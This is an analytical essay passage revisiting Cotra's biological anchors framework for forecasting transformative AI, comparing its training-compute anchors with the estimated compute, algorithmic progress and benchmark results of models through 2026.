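The table shows what each anchor leaves for engineers to do. The horizon lengths are typical values within wide ranges.

| Anchor | What engineers still have to do | Median (FLOP) | Reduction from 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | Train a brain-sized network on data points lasting about a year | 10^38 | 1,000 times |
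| Medium horizon | Train it on data points lasting about 9 hours | 3×10^34 | 3 million times |
| Genome | Find a genome-sized set of parameters using data points lasting about 5 years | 3×10^33 | 30 million times |
| Short horizon | Train a brain-sized network on data points lasting about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 10 billion times |
| Lifetime, unadjusted | Train an infant-like learner once | 10^24 | 10^17 times |

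These are the medians in Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's summary instead has 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one. Each typical horizon is a thousand times longer than the one before, so scaling from the medium estimate should give about 3×10^31 for the short horizon and 3×10^37 for the long one. Both versions are within a factor of about three of those figures, which is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

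With 10^14 data points, the short-horizon model needs about 100 million years of experience and the long-horizon model about 100 trillion. All the humans who ever lived have had about 2 trillion years of experience between them. So even if engineers skip 99.9% of evolution's computation, the long-horizon model needs about fifty times as much experience as all of those humans combined.

Cotra calls the long horizon a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It assumes that gradient descent works at this scale and that nobody finds a shortcut for teaching long-term skills. Its thousandfold reduction comes from multiplying separate guesses, not from estimating how much of natural selection was wasteful and subtracting that part.

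### How long does each test have to last?

Horizon length is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She considers horizons of a year or more because each comparison of two learners by natural selection took about a generation. But a generation is how long animals take to reproduce, and an engineer may need much less time to tell which learner is better.

Many useful jobs provide faster feedback. A customer service call lasts only a few minutes, and much of what a model has to learn is how to produce a sensible sentence, which it can practise one word at a time. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy.

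Engineers can also give a model feedback before anyone knows the final result. Parents praise a child for doing homework, although the benefits may take years to appear. Similarly, people could judge a model's individual decisions, or train a smaller model to predict their judgements and use it to grade a larger one. They could also break a long decision into short steps of reasoning, train the model on those, and then teach it to reproduce the conclusion directly. And if an action takes a year to have its effect, the model doesn't need to keep running during that year.

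Such feedback works only if people can recognise a good step. A parent knows that homework is useful because other people have already seen what happens to children who do it. Nobody has similar experience with what makes an artificial learner improve over several years. Engineers could use how well it learns in an hour to predict how well it will learn over a year, but the methods that help most over a year might look worse at first.

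Some long-term skills may also follow from short-term ones. A large model that learns arithmetic on increasingly long numbers may discover the general rules and apply them to much longer numbers. If planning generalizes in the same way, a model that learns to plan for an hour might need few examples of planning for a year.

But a few long examples can dominate the total. If 1% of a model's data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is still almost four days. One of Cotra's calculations uses ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last. If 80% of the data points use the shortest timescale, 80% of the remainder use the next, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% at each step, the average is 4.4 years.

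Training compute rises in proportion, by a factor of about 150,000. We have no independent way to choose between 20% and 80%, so the formula's FLOP estimate mostly reflects an intuition about how skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. Developers can at least investigate that intuition by testing whether a model trained on short tasks also does well on longer ones.

### Could engineers search for something as small as a genome?

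The genome anchor keeps the long tests but makes the thing being searched for much smaller, with one parameter for each of the genome's 750 million bytes. If engineers needed one data point for each parameter, the calculation would be:

10^16 FLOP/s × 1.8×10^8 seconds × 7.5×10^8 data points ≈ 1.4×10^33 FLOP

The horizon here is between five and six years. Cotra's median is 3×10^33 FLOP, so it corresponds to about two data points per parameter.

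This is 30 million times less than evolution's total, even though each test lasts longer than most animal generations, because the anchor requires only about a billion tests. Epoch AI notes that the anchor assumes developers can use gradients to search much more efficiently than evolution did. The estimate depends on that assumption because a short set of instructions can still be hard to find. The amount of data grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters only if each test gives useful information about many of them.

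Engineers would also need a way to turn so few parameters into a working brain-sized model. Each parameter would have to control about 13 million FLOP per second, whereas Cotra's range for ordinary networks stops at 1,000. Cells do this with a genome by reusing its instructions many times as the brain grows. Engineers would have to understand that process well enough to copy it, or invent another that works as well. If this were easy, Cotra argues, developers would already be doing it to save computation on language and image models.

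Gradient descent might not work on such a model either. Changing one parameter in an ordinary network usually has a small effect, but changing one growth instruction could alter millions of connections. The best direction for a tiny change might then be a poor guide to a larger one, and training would need far more data than the formula predicts.

On a different interpretation, the model can be an ordinary network with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the genome's size only indicates how many long-horizon examples it needs in training. Nearly all the data would be short-horizon examples that teach it language, vision and facts about the world. About a billion long-horizon examples would teach it whatever evolution had to put into the genome. Cotra finds this more plausible, since nobody has to invent an artificial genome. But a billion is enough only if the long-term part of learning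 can be separated from the rest, so that the whole network doesn't need more long-horizon examples.

Mice are a problem for both interpretations. Their genome is about as large as ours, but their brains are much smaller and need far fewer FLOP/s. If genome size determined how many long tests were necessary, developers in 2020 could have afforded to train a small model that was good at learning new tasks. Cotra took the lack of such a model as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. This evidence is not decisive, because even if the training was affordable, researchers may have chosen the wrong kind of network or the wrong tasks.

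## What do the AI systems trained so far show?

When Cotra compared the anchors in 2020, no AI system had used as much computation in training as a human brain performs in a lifetime. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models whose training probably took at least 10^25 FLOP, or ten times that amount. The table gives some of its estimates; the one for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's later summary of its findings.

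| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1×10^25 | 21 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8×10^25 | 38 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4×10^25 | 64 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5×10^26 | 150 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6×10^26 | 460 | High precision |
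| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5×10^26 | 500 | Approximate |

When a developer reveals a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI can calculate the total computation used in training. Otherwise it works from the number of chips and how long they ran, or infers the total from the model's test scores. When it tried the last method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This error hardly matters here, because the estimate of the computation in a human lifetime could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

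Estimates for the leading models of 2026 are much rougher. Epoch AI's summary that year still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although larger ones have almost certainly taken place. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained its September flagship on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. OpenAI called this its largest run yet but gave no figure in FLOP. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second for three months, the total would be about 8×10^26 FLOP, but the speed and the duration are both assumptions.

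In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took 10^27 FLOP, then lowered his guess to perhaps 5×10^26. He assumed that Anthropic used a third of a data centre with half a million chips for three months, at 30% of the chips' top speed. A commenter with slightly different assumptions got 1.3×10^27. The largest training runs of 2026 may therefore have used around a thousand human lifetimes' worth of computation.

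No AI system trained so far can have taken vastly more than 5×10^28 FLOP to train. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the whole site would need a year at top speed to reach that total.

All these figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 but probably more to develop, counting experiments. OpenAI's spending on computation for research was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and works at 40% of its top speed, $9 billion buys about 6×10^27 FLOP. These experiments are part of the engineers' outer search, and a year of them at one of the biggest AI companies took less than a ten-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor.

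### Allowing for better algorithms

Most of Cotra's figures are estimates of what a developer would need with the algorithms of 2020. Later systems get more out of each operation, so to compare them with her anchors we have to convert their training compute into effective compute, the amount that would have achieved the same result with 2020 methods:

effective FLOP = actual FLOP × (yearly gain)^(years since 2020)

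MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the yearly gain at roughly a factor of three. Grok 4 came out five years after Cotra's report, which gives:

5×10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 10^29 effective FLOP

The answer depends heavily on the yearly gain, because an error in it compounds five times.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Gain over five years | Grok 4 (effective FLOP) |
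|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 4 | 2×10^27 |
| 1.7 | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 13 | 7×10^27 |
| 3 | Training of language models | 243 | 10^29 |
| 4 | A 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 1,024 | 5×10^29 |
| 6 | Illustration: twice the usual estimate | 7,776 | 4×10^30 |
| 9 | Threefold gains in training and threefold gains afterwards | 59,049 | 3×10^31 |

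The last row uses an informal estimate by Anthropic, reported by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that improvements made after the main training run add another factor of three each year. These improvements include better prompts, access to software tools, and methods that let a model reason at length before it answers. But nearly all the improvements that researchers had studied dated from 2022 and 2023, so we can't assume the same rate for all five years. Reasoning at length also takes more computation each time the model runs, so part of the gain comes from shifting computation from training to use.

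Even the figures in the middle of the table are uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. One is based on the training compute needed to reach a fixed score, another is Amodei's guess, and the third is based on the falling price of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, so their agreement could be a coincidence. The rate also depends on the task. Cotra relied mainly on image classifiers, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research in which measured progress varied about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

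The conversion also assumes that 2020 methods would have produced the same system with more computation. This is reasonable for predicting text, but a 2020 model might never have learned to work through a long software project, however large the training run. If so, no conversion factor exists for that ability, and better measurements wouldn't provide one.

The conversion doesn't apply to the unadjusted 10^24 FLOP of a lifetime either, because a brain's learning algorithm doesn't depend on what engineers knew in 2020. It does apply to Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP. At a threefold yearly gain, Grok 4's converted training computation is about ten times that figure but a hundred times below her short-horizon median of 10^31. At a ninefold gain, it would be three times above the short-horizon median but a thousand times below the medium-horizon one. At any of these rates, no developer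 has come close to testing the anchors that require more computation.

### If it were cheap, wouldn't someone have done it?

Cotra discounted the lifetime anchor in 2020 partly because no company had yet trained a transformative model, or one with a massive economic impact. If the anchor was right, there was a large chance that companies could have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and she thought at least one of them would already have produced one or the other. The anchor also implied that AI's contribution to the economy might jump directly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions.

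Cotra's conclusion has held up. Companies have since trained models with more than 10^28 effective FLOP, on the usual estimates, but the economy is not growing ten times faster. Greenblatt guessed in April 2026 that general-purpose AI earned about $100 billion a year and accounted for around 0.5% of American output. The industry is large and has grown in steps, as Cotra expected.

Her premise that companies would quickly take up a profitable use of computation once they could afford it has held up less well. At the price she gives for AlphaStar, GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP would have cost about $200 million in 2020. OpenAI had reportedly finished training GPT-4 by August 2022. If algorithms became three times as efficient in each of those two years, matching GPT-4 with 2020 algorithms would have cost about $2 billion. Several technology companies could have paid that, and the result would have been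 enormously valuable, but nobody tried. The lack of large training runs in 2020 was therefore weak evidence that they would be unprofitable, since it may have shown only that few people with money believed in them.

The argument is stronger now because companies are looking. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single site could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. GPT-4's run took about 21 human lifetimes' worth of computation, so the site could make more than 400 lifetime-sized attempts every month. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025. With so many expensive runs, a developer who found a way to train an equally capable system with 10^24 FLOP would save a great deal of money.

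Nobody has announced a human-like AI system. This makes it less likely that a method needing only a human lifetime's worth of computation is close to what engineers already do. But companies can only test algorithms that someone has thought of, and most of the money goes into variations on one family. If the brain's learning algorithm is quite different, as Byrnes supposes, we would learn little about it from a thousand training runs with transformers.

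### A child's words and a model's

A child and a language model differ most in how much language they get. A child gets fewer than 100 million words in roughly the first 13 years, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023). Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives nearly 16 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. The model was therefore trained on more than 100,000 times as many words as the child gets.

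The gap in computation is much smaller than the gap in words. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 4×10^23 FLOP in 13 years, and the model used about 90 times as much. The ratios differ because the brain does far more computation for each word heard than the model does for each word in its training data.

| | Child to age 13 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10^8 | 1.2×10^13 | 120,000 |
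| Total computation (FLOP) | 4×10^23 | 3.8×10^25 | 90 |
| Computation per word (FLOP) | 4×10^15 | 3×10^12 | 1/1,300 |

The table suggests that a brain is like a very large model trained on very little data, although most of a child's brain activity is unrelated to the word it has just heard. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the best balance between size and data in AI systems also held for brains, a brain would learn most efficiently from about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. Engineers have had plenty of text and limited computation, so they have had little reason to build systems that learn as much as possible from each word. AI systems' inefficient use of data is therefore not a direct measure of how far they are from the lifetime anchor's FLOP.

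Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected in 2024 that counting words leaves out almost everything a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8×10^7 seconds. He assumed two million fibres in the optic nerves, each carrying ten bytes a second:

5.8×10^7 seconds × 2×10^6 fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

This was about fifty times the text in the largest language models' training data at the time. In later talks he used one byte per fibre per second, which lowers the child's total to about 10^14 bytes, close to the amount of text used to train newer models.

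LeCun uses the comparison to argue that text alone won't produce human-level intelligence. It also weakens the claim that children learn from very little data. But much of what reaches the eye is redundant, since one moment looks very like the next, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any visual input. This shows that a child doesn't need 10^15 bytes of images, but not that words are enough, because blind people still have touch, hearing and movement. Estimates of a child's data differ by a factor of at least a million depending on whether they include images or only words, if a word is about five bytes.

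The BabyLM Challenge tests what a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, including much speech to children, dialogue and simple books, and the organisers test the models' grammar and language understanding. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning design in the first round outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. In the second round, in 2024, the organisers found a strong relationship between the computation a team used and its average score. They limited the amount of training in the third round, in 2025, and new training objectives and architectures tended to do best.

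These results are good evidence that a network can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. They don't test whether it can learn to plan a project or do a job, and these small models can't. The models also match a child only in the number of words they're given. A typical entry with 100 million parameters that reads the text ten times uses about 10^18 FLOP, around half a million times less than a person's brain uses by age 13. A proper test of the lifetime anchor would combine a child's experience and computation, and would need an algorithm that could use both.

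MacAskill and Moorhouse say that language models seem to learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans" for the computation involved. In a footnote, they explain that this figure comes from a supposition rather than a measurement. They assumed that a future "GPT-6" would use 10^29 FLOP and be as capable as a human, then divided that amount by the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can't have used 10^29 FLOP, since even the largest data centre would need about two years at top speed to do that much. If it used 10^27 FLOP and is as capable as a person, it took 1,000 times as much computation as a single human does. If it isn't as capable, we don't know how many times more computation human-like AI needs, because nobody knows how much would make today's methods match a human. The factor might be 100,000 or far larger, or there might be no such factor because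 those methods can't match a human with any amount of computation.

### Does training resemble evolution or a childhood?

Comparing a training run with a lifetime assumes that the two are the same kind of process. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. When someone uses the model, it can also learn from the prompt, such as from a few examples of a new task, without changing its parameters.

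Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in October 2025 that pre-training is a "crappy evolution", meaning the practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn other things. He said that pre-training gives a model a great deal of knowledge and also develops general machinery for reasoning and for learning within a prompt. He suspects that the knowledge sometimes gets in the way, and he would like to keep mainly the machinery.

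In February 2026, Amodei similarly told Patel that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and human learning, and that learning within a prompt falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, the closest equivalent to a human's working life comes after training, inside a long prompt or on the job.

There are good reasons to compare pre-training to evolution. A network begins pre-training with random parameters, whereas an infant begins with a brain that evolution has prepared. After pre-training, the network can learn a new task from a handful of examples, which it couldn't do before. Cotra expected this kind of meta-learning to be necessary. Developers can also copy the trained network for every later use, much as each child inherits a genome.

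But pre-training also teaches a model facts such as the capital of Peru and the rules of cricket, which children learn from other people rather than inherit in their genomes. The analogy with evolution therefore accounts for only some of the computation, and nobody knows how much of the 5×10^26 FLOP went into developing the ability to learn and how much went into learning facts.

If we follow the analogy anyway, we should compare training with evolution and the prompt with a human lifetime. Grok 4's training used the computation of 500 human lifetimes, but that is only about 5×10^-15 of the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimates for evolution. The prompt is also far shorter than a lifetime. A person would need about 93 hours to read a million tokens, while Cotra's lifetime lasts a billion seconds, or about 280,000 hours.

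The model keeps nothing after the prompt ends unless a developer retrains it or gives it some form of notes. A person who forgot everything after 93 hours could do many tasks but would struggle to become good at a profession. Notes help, as they do for people, and Amodei suggested that long prompts might make a separate method of learning on the job unnecessary, though this is still a forecast. Developers have worked out less about the model's counterpart to a human lifetime than about any other part of the comparison.

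### What the systems of late 2026 can do

The best models have improved very quickly on the usual tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks Astra first on an index that combines many benchmarks, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The index compares models with each other and doesn't include a human-level score.

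ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to the anchors because it tests how well a system learns something unfamiliar. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) confirms this score but also gives a much lower one. The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the game.

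| Test set-up | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for every developer's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with context-management features that OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

The standard figure is the fair one for comparing models. The higher score shows what the same model can do when better software manages which information stays available to it as the game goes on, a problem close to the weakness in memory described above. The higher score is still a legitimate result, since people use notebooks too, although a person doesn't need an engineer to design the notebook first. Even 62.7% is a remarkable rise from 0.5% six months earlier, and it counts against the idea that these models can only repeat what they have read.

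Learning a small game is still far from learning a job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a result that predates Astra. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours.

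Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an employee. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the best publicly available models could handle tasks of a little over an hour if they had to succeed in 80% of attempts. He guessed that Anthropic's best model matched a randomly chosen engineer on tasks of about five hours, for typical engineering work inside the company, weighted by value. On some tasks whose results are easy to check, he thought AI could do work that would take the best experts months, given a suitable set-up and a lot of computation. He saw much less progress on tasks that are conceptually tricky or hard to check, such as making good new forecasts about AI.

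METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon length is how much experience a model needs during training before it gets useful feedback. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats the two as the same when it says that the short-horizon anchor is "ruled out" because models have already mastered tasks lasting seconds. Models that learned mostly by predicting one token at a time can now do several hours' work, which is evidence that long skills can develop from short feedback. This makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible, contrary to the retrospective's conclusion, although the evidence is weaker because developers now also train models on longer tasks.

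### If these systems are human-like, and if they aren't

Some of the people who build or supply these systems think artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believes his company has reached it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that "AGI has arrived", though Nvidia sold the chips and so has a commercial interest in the claim. Brockman also fairly describes AGI as "this blurry thing". We can still work out what it would imply for the anchors if AGI has been reached, and what it would imply if it hasn't.

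Suppose Astra is human-like and took about 10^27 FLOP to train. That would equal 7×10^29 effective FLOP if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for six years, or 5×10^31 if it grew sixfold each year. Cotra's short-horizon median lies within this range. Her adjusted lifetime figure would be at least 70 times too low, and her evolution anchor would be at least two billion times too high because developers would have skipped nearly all of evolution's search.

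The models learned from text that people with evolved brains wrote, so someone who favours the evolution anchor could argue that evolution did part of the work for them. This is probably true, and it may be the main reason why training took so little computation. The anchor is still a poor forecast, because developers already have the text and don't need to repeat the evolution that led to it.

A human-like Astra wouldn't prove that one lifetime of computation is the right amount either, because its training would have taken about a thousand lifetimes in raw FLOP. But no single person knows as much law, chemistry and medicine as a leading language model, or as many languages. Some of those thousand lifetimes went into learning what many different experts know, and a system that had to match just one of them might have needed less computation. We can't tell how much less, since nobody has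 trained a model that has one person's knowledge and a full set of human abilities.

If Astra isn't human-like, the same figures become a lower limit for the methods developers have tried so far. About 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would not be enough. Most of the probability Cotra gave to the lifetime anchor would be ruled out, because more than half of it lay below 7×10^29 effective FLOP. The larger anchors would all remain possible, and the systems trained so far would not help us choose between 10^34 and 10^41.

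That limit holds only if more computation would supply what the models lack. If they mainly lack a way to keep learning after training, a training run a hundred times larger might not narrow the gap, while a better algorithm might close it with no extra computation.

Clearly, no system so far has met Cotra's definition of transformative AI, though companies may take years to make full use of a system that is already capable enough. It is less clear whether any system matches her virtual human. Astra may well be better than most people at self-contained problems with checkable answers, but a remote worker also has to be reliable and learn the job over months. The published tests provide little evidence about learning over months, and METR's longest reliable measurement is two working days.

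## How far does the choice of reference point change a forecast?

Existing AI systems haven't shown which anchor is right, so forecasters who use the anchors have to divide their probability among them. Cotra gave one weight to each of six anchors and a seventh to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of them suggests.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
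|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of them | Higher | 10% | 100% |

She started with the evolution anchor, which requires the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough with the methods of 2020, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be. The difference is 10%, which she gave the evolution anchor as its weight. She could see how someone might lower the 80% to about a third.

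She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because she thought training shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to hours or days. Reducing it to seconds or minutes would take a factor of 100,000 or more. She still gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training computation. She says these weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person.

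### From FLOP to a date

Cotra then estimated when an AI project could afford each amount of computation, based on the price of chips, willingness to spend and progress in algorithms. At 2020 prices, a billion dollars bought about 10^26 FLOP. She assumed that someone would spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2025, and that spending would then double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output. She also assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if training it needed more computation than the evolution anchor.

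*Biological Anchors* estimates a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The running total in the table passes 50% at the medium horizon, so that anchor largely determines the 2052 date. The anchors that require the least computation account for most of the probability in the early years. About half of the probability that transformative AI won't arrive by 2100 comes from the report's 10% chance that none of the anchors is enough.

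Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, and AI had progressed faster than she expected. She had also come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, which in effect gives more weight to an anchor that requires less computation.

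### What thirteen factors of ten are worth

The adjusted lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor differ by a factor of 10^13. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed to cross that gap is:

years = 13 ÷ log10(g)

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that forecasters had expected 3.6-fold yearly growth and that the actual rate was 10.7-fold. The table also includes a slower rate, 2.5-fold, from another account of the earlier forecasts.

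| Gap above the adjusted lifetime anchor | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (10^3) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Medium horizon (3×10^6) | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Long horizon (10^10) | 25 | 18 | 10 |
| Evolution (10^13) | 33 | 23 | 13 |

As long as computation keeps growing exponentially, even a very large difference in the amount required changes the forecast by only a modest amount of time. But growth at either pace, 3.6 or 10.7, probably won't last long enough for this to hold.

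The 10.7 combines 3.6-fold growth in actual computation with a threefold gain from better algorithms. Much of the growth in computation comes from companies spending about 2.5 times as much each year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost around $100 trillion thirteen years later, roughly the world's annual output. The 3.6-fold growth would have to last 23 years. Cotra assumed limits on both spending and chips. She capped the computation a dollar could ever buy at 10^24 FLOP, about ten million times the 2020 amount.

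Algorithms would also have to become about a million times more efficient in those thirteen years. There is a rough precedent in software that solves a standard set of scheduling and planning problems. According to Cotra's figures, quoted in the retrospective, its running time on fixed hardware halved every 13 months for 21 years. That made it nearly 700,000 times faster, but over a longer period and on a much narrower problem. AI systems that help with research could speed up progress in algorithms, though, so growth won't necessarily slow as soon as spending does.

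Forecasters have disagreed widely about these inputs too. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a tournament. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record) expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. If spending grew that slowly, choosing an anchor that requires more computation would push the forecast date back much further.

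### Did algorithms cause the error?

The retrospective argues that most of Cotra's assumptions held up, but that her date was about twenty years too late because she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year and they actually improved by 200%. She had said she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

Her date can't be checked against events yet, because 2052 hasn't arrived and she gave only a 10% chance to 2031 or earlier. The retrospective compares her forecast with newer ones. But her assumption about how fast algorithms improve does look much too low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. After limiting the comparison to open models and allowing for cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. That gain is in the cost of running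 models, not training them, so it supports the 200% figure but doesn't confirm it.

The retrospective's growth figures need to be read carefully. They come from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. The number 3.6 appears twice, once as the actual growth in computation alone and once as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected.

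The second use is hard to reconcile with Cotra's assumptions. She expected spending to double every two and a half years, which is 1.32-fold growth a year, and algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year. For total growth to be 3.6-fold a year, the computation that chips provide per dollar would have to grow 2.1-fold a year, but recently it has grown only about 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold. Crox instead compares actual growth of about 12-fold with 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's original model.

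How much of the error we can attribute to algorithms depends on whose figures we use. If we measure the shortfall in factors of ten, algorithms account for about three quarters of it on the retrospective's figures but only about half on Crox's. Growth in spending and computation explains most of the rest.

The retrospective also reports that Crox's recalculation with updated growth figures gives a date of 2030. But besides updating the growth rates, Crox lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2×10^32 effective FLOP, because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

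| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

His average became 2030 once he also considered slower and faster scenarios. Lowering the requirement changed the forecast more than speeding up growth did, so how much computation human-like AI needs still mattered a great deal. Crox's lower requirement is a rough guess, since nobody has a precise measure of what share of research tasks AI can do.

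### Holding only one anchor

The retrospective also claims that the choice of anchor hardly matters. If we keep only a brain-sized model with a medium horizon of hours to days, the forecast barely changes, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This is right about Cotra's median, since her weights put 35% below the medium horizon and 35% above it.

But the cancellation comes from the weights she chose. If the medium horizon's 30% is moved to the lifetime anchor, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together have 55%, and the median falls to around 10^31 FLOP, about 3,000 times less than before. According to the retrospective, differences between horizons also matter little when AI has twelve factors of ten to cross. But the short- and long-horizon medians are seven factors of ten apart, more than half of that distance.

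When a forecast uses only one anchor, no other anchors offset the effect of that choice. On Cotra's original assumptions, the evolution anchor alone gives roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2100, while the lifetime anchor alone would have given even odds within about a decade of her report.

The next table updates the comparison, starting from the estimate of 7×10^29 effective FLOP for one of the largest training runs of 2026. In the first scenario, 10.7-fold growth continues indefinitely. In the others, spending stops growing in 2030, and chips then improve 1.4-fold a year.

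| Anchor's median | Growth never slows | Spending stops growing in 2030 | Algorithms also slow to Cotra's 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2034 | 2036 | 2046 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2041 | 2057 |

These are dates when developers could afford the computation, not predictions of when AI will arrive. They show that the choice of anchor makes less difference now than it did in 2020, but still matters if growth slows. Someone who accepts the short-horizon anchor should expect transformative AI very soon, while someone who accepts the evolution anchor might not expect it until the 2050s.

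The adjusted lifetime anchor no longer gives a future date. Its supporters have to say either that more than 10^28 FLOP is needed or that nobody has found the right algorithm. If the algorithm is missing, the date depends on when someone discovers it, which we can't predict from a graph of computing power.

### Can biology set the price at all?

Yudkowsky thinks all of these calculations start in the wrong place, because a designed system may use computation quite differently from a brain or an evolving population. We therefore can't work out how much computation the system needs from how much the brain or population needs, just as we can't work out how much petrol a car needs from how much a horse eats.

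*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* illustrates the problem with Moravec's 1988 forecast. The essay's imaginary Moravec expects supercomputers to reach his estimate of the brain's speed by about 2010, and strong AI to follow. He adds that an error of a factor of 100 would move the date by only about seven years. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Exponential growth in computing power limited how far an error in the number of operations could move the date, but it couldn't correct the assumption that AI needed only a fast enough computer.

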